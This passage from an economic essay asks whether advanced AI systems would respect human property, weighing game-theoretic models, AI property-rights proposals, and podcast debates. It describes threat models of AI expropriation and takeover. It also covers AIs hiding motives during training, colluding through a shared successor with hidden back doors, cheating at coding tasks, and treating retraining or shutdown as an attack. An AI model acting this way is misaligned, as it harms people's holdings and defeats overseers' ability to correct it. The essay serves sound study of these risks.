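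**Trade on credit.** Finally, suppose the AI has only one chance to steal, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It will steal any zinc that people have ready for sale, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can take the little they have, worth s, do something else worth I, or pay in advance for zinc worth E that they will make later. Thompson now assumes that S > E > I > s. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, where β is its discount factor for the wait. If E is 40 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.75. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would take the little they have. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

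Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his better outcomes can still be bad. He accepts that his argument about a single AI also covers slavery in which the owner feeds and educates people because this raises their output.

The trade-on-credit result also depends on a change of assumption. In the games with rivals or a single AI, the AI gains more by raiding people who have already been robbed than by buying from them. In the last game, it has to gain more by buying than by raiding. That is plausible only if people can cut their production to almost nothing and still survive.

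### What the games assume about people

The condition for skimming or taxing is the repeated-dealing condition in different notation. The AI's immediate gain from theft is S − T, or 50. Its yearly gain from people's continued cooperation, which corresponds to v, is T − s, or 30. Thompson's AI is restrained because he assumes that v is positive. If it could take over the mine and dig at least 50 a year by itself, v would be zero or less, and the AI would steal however patient it was.

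Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. However, its discount factor (δ) also depends on what it can do with stolen resources. If it can double them in a year, one unit next year is worth only half a unit today, however long it expects to live. Its δ is then 0.5, below the 0.625 required for it to refrain from expropriating.

A bigger difficulty for shareholders is that people in these games protect themselves by threatening to produce less, which workers can do but shareholders can't. The AI could take every share in Norvale and still tax the people who work in its quarries. So even where all of Thompson's conditions hold, they protect people's future work better than their existing property.

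Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might bribe it not to harm them in other ways, for example through pollution. But an AI that doesn't need human work or new funding may still want the land, power stations and computers that people own. It would also be hard to bribe, since people would have to offer something it wanted and couldn't take.

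### Does human output stay worth having?

Thompson thinks people will still have something to offer because of comparative advantage. An AI may be better than people at mining zinc, but if its computers can do something far more valuable, such as designing spacecraft, it gains by leaving the mining to people.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more precise account of what human work would be worth if computers could do every kind of work, using different amounts of computing power for different tasks. Some work is a "bottleneck": the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production is an example. As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, because the fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may still do such work too, and some other work, such as live performance, may stay entirely human.

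Wages remain positive, but no higher than the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. If replacing a quarryman takes 1,000 units of computing power and each unit can produce 0.05 elsewhere, he can't earn more than 50. His wage stays there while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that total computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but that in his AI economy nobody would miss them. In that economy, threatening to stop work would do little to restrain an AI.

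Positive wages don't protect people from expropriation either, because people also use resources. Suppose the land that feeds and houses the quarryman would bring the AI 80 a year as a solar farm. His work is worth 50, so an AI that can take the land gains 30 by taking it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly argues that people are unlikely to produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

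*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that trade benefits both sides only if each can refuse and be no worse off than before, a condition the theory of comparative advantage leaves out. If England conquered Portugal, its ruler might still have cloth and wine made wherever that was most efficient, but the Portuguese could end up worse off than without trade. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already safe, but it doesn't make their property safe. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even if their property is safe, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the pay is enough to live on.

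Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, since they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they do now. He acknowledges that this fails if workers compete with AI for other scarce resources such as land, but replies that people would still gain overall because they also own the land. That assumes their property rights survive, which is in doubt. *AGI will not make labor worthless* has the same problem, because it relies partly on people owning the AIs and spending the gains on things that other people make.

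There are several suggestions for what people could still supply:

- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proposes physical work. Moving around and handling objects may take so much computing power that people keep some essential jobs for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing.
- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking what AI systems have done, taking responsibility when they fail, and work that people value for its human connection.
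- *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that unusual combinations of human skills can keep their value beside AI copies, although the copies reduce the premium people earn for scarce skills.

Physical work is the most promising of these restraints, because an AI that wants factories needs them built, whatever its goals. But better robots would remove the need for human workers. Human connection and human checking are mainly valuable to other people, so an AI would care about them only if it wanted to please people or needed their permission.

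None of these is a need for human savings, either. An AI that hires a builder has a reason to pay him and keep him healthy, but the builder's pension fund could still lose its shares.

### Would property survive at all?

*On owning galaxies* rejects some people's expectation that owners of shares in AI companies will one day exchange them for moons and galaxies. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only because someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weak, so the Spanish took their gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign their property away, and an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. *Dos Capital* also doubts that anyone would respect private property indefinitely on the scale of galaxies.

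The Aztec example also supports part of Thompson's argument. The Spanish could seize existing gold, but they needed living people to work the fields and mines, and they exploited that labor for centuries. The conquered people lost most of their property but kept some value to the Spanish as workers.

Replying to the essay, the writer Scott Alexander said that nobody will get anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But companies now train their models to follow a written specification, which includes obeying the law. He thinks that if this training continues to work, money and property could survive because rich and powerful people support the existing order and nobody has time to replace it. An executive who wanted to rewrite the specification for his own benefit would have to get past his staff, the shareholders and the government.

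Other commenters were unconvinced. Some pointed out that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests they haven't fully absorbed their specifications. Another argued that a whole company might agree to train its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense. The controllers would then be people again, but they would need outside investors no more than the AI does.

Alexander's defense of property relies on AI following rules because its makers trained it to, rather than on AI needing human money. Of the restraints on controlling owners, this is closest to social norms. People can shape an AI's values before it takes control, an advantage that Norvale's minority investors don't have with the Brandts. But it is still hard to tell scruples from fear, since an AI may behave well only while people can retrain it or switch it off. Thompson notes that advanced systems are likely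 to have strong incentives to hide such a motive during training.

### Human controllers live under states

The comparison with companies is weakest where it concerns force. A controller may be far stronger than his minority investors, but he is weaker than the state, which in Russia imprisoned Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the controlling owner of Yukos. He also needs a state to protect his own wealth, because even stolen money is safe only where courts make banks return it, so he would endanger that wealth by abolishing property.

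All the evidence about controllers' restraint, including the evidence from countries with bad courts, comes from people whom a government could arrest, tax or cut off from their money. We can infer little from it about an AI that no government could treat this way. Distance could make enforcement harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years.

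Governments may have more influence before AI systems become that strong. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, so that an AI has something to gain from peaceful trade and something to lose from a war. Without these rights, they argue, people and AIs will each do best by permanently disempowering the other, even if the side that does so suffers heavy losses. In the repeated-dealing formula, the rights raise v. The proposal can work only if people still have something that AIs want to buy, or if AIs come to value the property system for other reasons. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* describes one such reason, which is that AIs may fear being expropriated next.

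## Would AI systems honour human ownership for each other's sake?

An AI that has no use for people's money may still need other AIs to lend to it, supply it and leave its property alone. If those AIs would stop trusting it for taking people's property, that property might be safe even when people had nothing left to offer. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks this could happen if AIs can own property too.

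### The fear of being next

The property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and share out the money, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so there would also be less to buy with the proceeds.

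Something like this happened in Russia after the revolution of 1917, when the Bolsheviks took factories and grain without paying for them. As Assadi told Daniel Filan, in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60%. (Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of this.)

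Suppose AIs do all the work and people live on rents and dividends. The AIs vary in strength, and all of them own property. If the strong ones took everything people had, the weak ones would learn that owners can lose their property once they stop being useful. The weak AIs still have jobs, but newer systems will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings as people do. They therefore have a reason to oppose the seizure.

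How much risk it would take to deter an AI from helping to seize people's property depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 10 units of the world's 100 units of wealth, and the AIs would divide those 10 in proportion to what each already has. An AI with 9 units would then have 10. Ignoring growth and impatience, it should refuse if taking part adds more than a 10% chance of later losing everything, since 90% of 10 is 9. The threshold always equals people's share of the wealth, so the added risk would have to exceed 50% if people owned half of everything, but only 1% if they owned 1%. By this reasoning, people's property is safest when they own little of the total, which is roughly what Assadi expects in the long run.

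The argument requires AIs to own property, because an AI that owns nothing has no property to fear losing. It also requires that every AI need the rest of the economy, and that no AI hate people enough to hurt them when doing so would harm itself. Finally, most AIs must either expect newer systems to overtake them or want to retire, though Assadi mentions retirement without relying on it.

Filan asks why a company would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answers that the company could train the AI to hand them over, or the law could give the company a share of them. But a company that can reliably train an AI to give away its wages can presumably also train it to leave people's savings alone, and property rights would then add little. Assadi grants that the proposal would be pointless if developers could guarantee such training forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift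 over many generations, so property rights might protect people after training no longer does.

### When one group's loss worries another

Taking from one group harms a controller's standing with a second group only if the second group sees the act as evidence of how the controller will treat it. Suppose Norvale's AI manager deals with other AIs that are unsure what kind of system it is, as investors were unsure about Anna Brandt. They think there is a 50% chance that it respects everyone's property, 40% that it would take from people but never from an AI, and 10% that it would take from anyone weak enough.

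If the AI then robs Norvale's human shareholders, the other AIs can rule out that it respects everyone. Their estimate of the chance that it would also rob a weak AI rises from 10% to 20%. If they had started with a 40% chance that it would rob both humans and weak AIs, and a 10% chance that it would rob only humans, that estimate would have risen from 40% to 80%. If they had been certain that no AI would ever rob another, the theft would not have worried them.

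The United States drew this kind of line in the 1830s, when President Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars with them became more costly. But white landowners in the next county had no reason to think that the government would take their farms.

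Investors make similar distinctions. The bank that can seize Anna's crusher doesn't mind that she has robbed her shareholders. Investors came back to Yukos after its owners stripped the subsidiaries, because the owners now wanted to sell shares and new shareholders could reasonably expect better treatment than the old ones had received. The state's later attack on Yukos, by contrast, lowered the share prices of other transparent Russian companies, whose shareholders could see that they were in the same position. Treating one group well may also reassure another, as when Mexican controllers who had kept clean records found outside finance.

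Seizing one group's property can also directly hurt another group, even if that second group feels safe from seizure itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not get their money back, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

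Shares could connect AIs and people in the same way. If an AI and a human pensioner own the same class of Norvale shares, overpaying Brandt Haulage takes from both. To rob only the pensioner, a controller would need a method that singled people out, such as cancelling human-owned shares. The economist Robin Hanson recommends this kind of mixing in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He wants people and robots to live intermingled, so that alliances of shared interest include both, and to use similar institutions to keep the peace.

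### A rule that protects only AIs

AIs might agree to respect only each other's property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that other AIs would not see an AI that took people's belongings as a thief. Similarly, a farmer's neighbors don't see him as a thief for taking eggs from his hen.

Human societies have kept up rules like this for a long time. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced debts and land titles between white people while the law let them own black people. Banks accepted enslaved people as collateral for loans. Property was secure among the people the law counted as owners, even though the law denied it to everyone else.

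Filan suggests a rule based on usefulness, under which anyone who still does something valuable keeps their property. Assadi replies that every AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to oppose that rule, since it would lose its savings. This is persuasive, but much less so against a rule that protects all AIs and no people. That rule would still cover obsolete AIs, so a weak system could support it without expecting to lose its own savings.

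A weaker AI would have to worry that the strong AIs might change the rule again, perhaps to protect only systems above a certain level of ability. How much it worried would depend on how natural the line between AIs and people seemed. Assadi doubts that this would be the most important division, because AIs will differ greatly from one another and many will work in organizations alongside people. He adds that most ways of dividing the world into two camps do not lead to war. He thinks denying AIs rights would itself draw the line between them and people, because it would give all AIs the same grievance.

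Filan also imagines strong AIs that will never become obsolete and do 60% of the work, while weaker ones do the other 40%. The strong ones have no retirement to protect. Assadi answers that if the strong AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan replies that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and, unlike human conquerors, run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi responds that the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first, and that small systems may remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work. In that case, a strong AI that seized the small systems' computers would have to build more small systems to replace them.

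All of this assumes that AIs judge each other by past conduct. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them all. Other AIs could then check whether Norvale's AI would ever rob an AI, and they would learn nothing new from its treatment of people. Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. An AI that helps to build the third AI could also hide a back door in it.

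Filan has a related worry that AIs might suddenly gain a way of cooperating that people lack. Language let people make agreements that ants can't take part in, and it would be a strange coincidence if people already had every ability of this kind. Assadi replies that there may not be another such leap, that some AIs would miss it too and share people's fears, and that people might be able to enhance themselves. He also compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand how Amazon works but isn't robbed by it. A weakness of this comparison is that the ice cream seller and Amazon are both subject to a government stronger than either of them.

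Farm animals are a more troubling comparison. If fear of being treated the same way later were a strong motive, people who expect powerful AIs might stop killing pigs to set a good example. Filan points out that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans, whereas AIs will certainly know that newer AIs are coming. But his second point doesn't explain why people who work on AI risk still eat meat, since they have thought about it most.

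### One AI, a sudden meeting, or a partial taking

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI rapidly surpasses everyone else, because that AI would have no other AIs to reassure and no economy to preserve. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction would be in about the same range if governments followed his advice, and perhaps double that if they didn't. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a single dominant AI as quite plausible. It adds that several AIs might merge or build one successor together, so a world that starts with many AIs might not stay that way.

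Conquerors have also destroyed societies outside their own legal system. Tasmania had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800, and its people had lost many of their technologies. Colonists killed many of them in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. The settlers kept recognizing each other's titles to the land they had taken.

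Assadi considers this the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational for the takers. He thinks the case of AIs and people will differ because the gap in ability will start out smaller, and both will have lived under the same property law before it grows. The speed of AI progress is therefore very important. If AIs improve slowly, they will spend decades earning wages and buying shares under human law. If they improve quickly, they may have little stake in that law when they become strong enough to ignore it.

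An AI might also take a lot without taking everything. Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokees and other tribes to adopt modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then give up most of the rest in a partly forced sale. Assadi thinks this plan made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. An AI could likewise leave shareholders a comfortable income and take most of what they own. Other AIs might find that much less alarming than total expropriation.

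Even a widely respected rule may fail if enough AIs have a chance to break it. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking something from people. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, and after the first theft the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning. He hopes that AIs would police each other, as the American government should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land.

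### Trade worth more than an attack

Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on trade between AIs and people. They start with a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts. The payoffs are:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
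| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. They can't fix this with a contract not to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

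But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking. This works only if neither side knows in advance which trade will be the last. Otherwise, cooperation would unravel backwards from the last trade, as it did with Norvale's last kiln.

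Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But with a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily trade, this means valuing next year's gains at at least about 80% of today's, which a patient AI could easily do, but with yearly trade hardly anyone is patient enough. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold doesn't matter, but trade has to be large and frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

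Even then, trade doesn't guarantee peace. If people or AIs expect the other side to attack, their best choice is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

AIs have less reason to keep the peace when people have little left to trade. Suppose the gain from trade shrinks by 0.1% with each trade. Even if an AI values future gains as much as present ones, all future trades are worth only 3,000 to it, so an AI that could win 5,000 by attacking would do so immediately, while people were still useful to it. Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights stop protecting people once people have nothing to offer. People can sell land and computers only until the AIs own them, and after that they can offer only their labor.

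Whether human labor stays valuable depends partly on which resources the AIs lack. If they are short of computer chips, they may pay people to do work that would otherwise tie up chips, since people don't need chips to live. If they are short of energy, which people do need, they have a reason to cut off people's supply. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for AIs far more capable than people, but they accept that some AIs might be too powerful to need it. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs to be considered for rights are that strong.

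The threat of destruction can preserve peace for longer, though on worse terms. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But suppose the AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%. They could then expect about 93% from fighting, so people could keep at most 7% by agreement. People who owned more than that would have to give some of it up to avoid a war.

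### A stake in existing law

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the best protection for people's wealth is to make existing law useful to AIs. He argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, people will depend on their shares and on taxes that governments collect from AIs. Both will be worthless if the law that creates them does not survive.

People start in a strong position because they own the computers, factories and capital. AI-run firms would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying power from people than by building their own economy in a desert. Patel expects firms that stay within human law to outcompete those that leave it, as long as the law doesn't burden them too much.

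He compares the arrangement to the way working Americans support the old. Someone earning a six-figure salary passes on roughly 20% of it to retirees, mostly without any special affection for them, because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. If the tax were 99%, many would leave. Hanson had used a similar comparison in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he argues that robots who gain power gradually and lawfully would have no more reason to exterminate people than people have to exterminate retirees.

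But retirees can vote, and workers expect to be old one day. An AI will never be human, so it would identify with human retirees only if it expected the same rule to cover obsolete AIs. One reader replied to Patel that groups that lose all their economic power rarely if ever seem to keep their political power. If people lost their political power this way, a stronger state would no longer make AIs pay.

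The factories and power contracts give people less influence over time. A firm that leases a car factory this year can use the profits to build a better one, and then it no longer needs the lease. The owners would then be in much the same position as shareholders whose money a company has already spent. Patel's advice is therefore most useful early, while AI-run firms still have something to gain from dealing with people and can get used to relying on the same courts.
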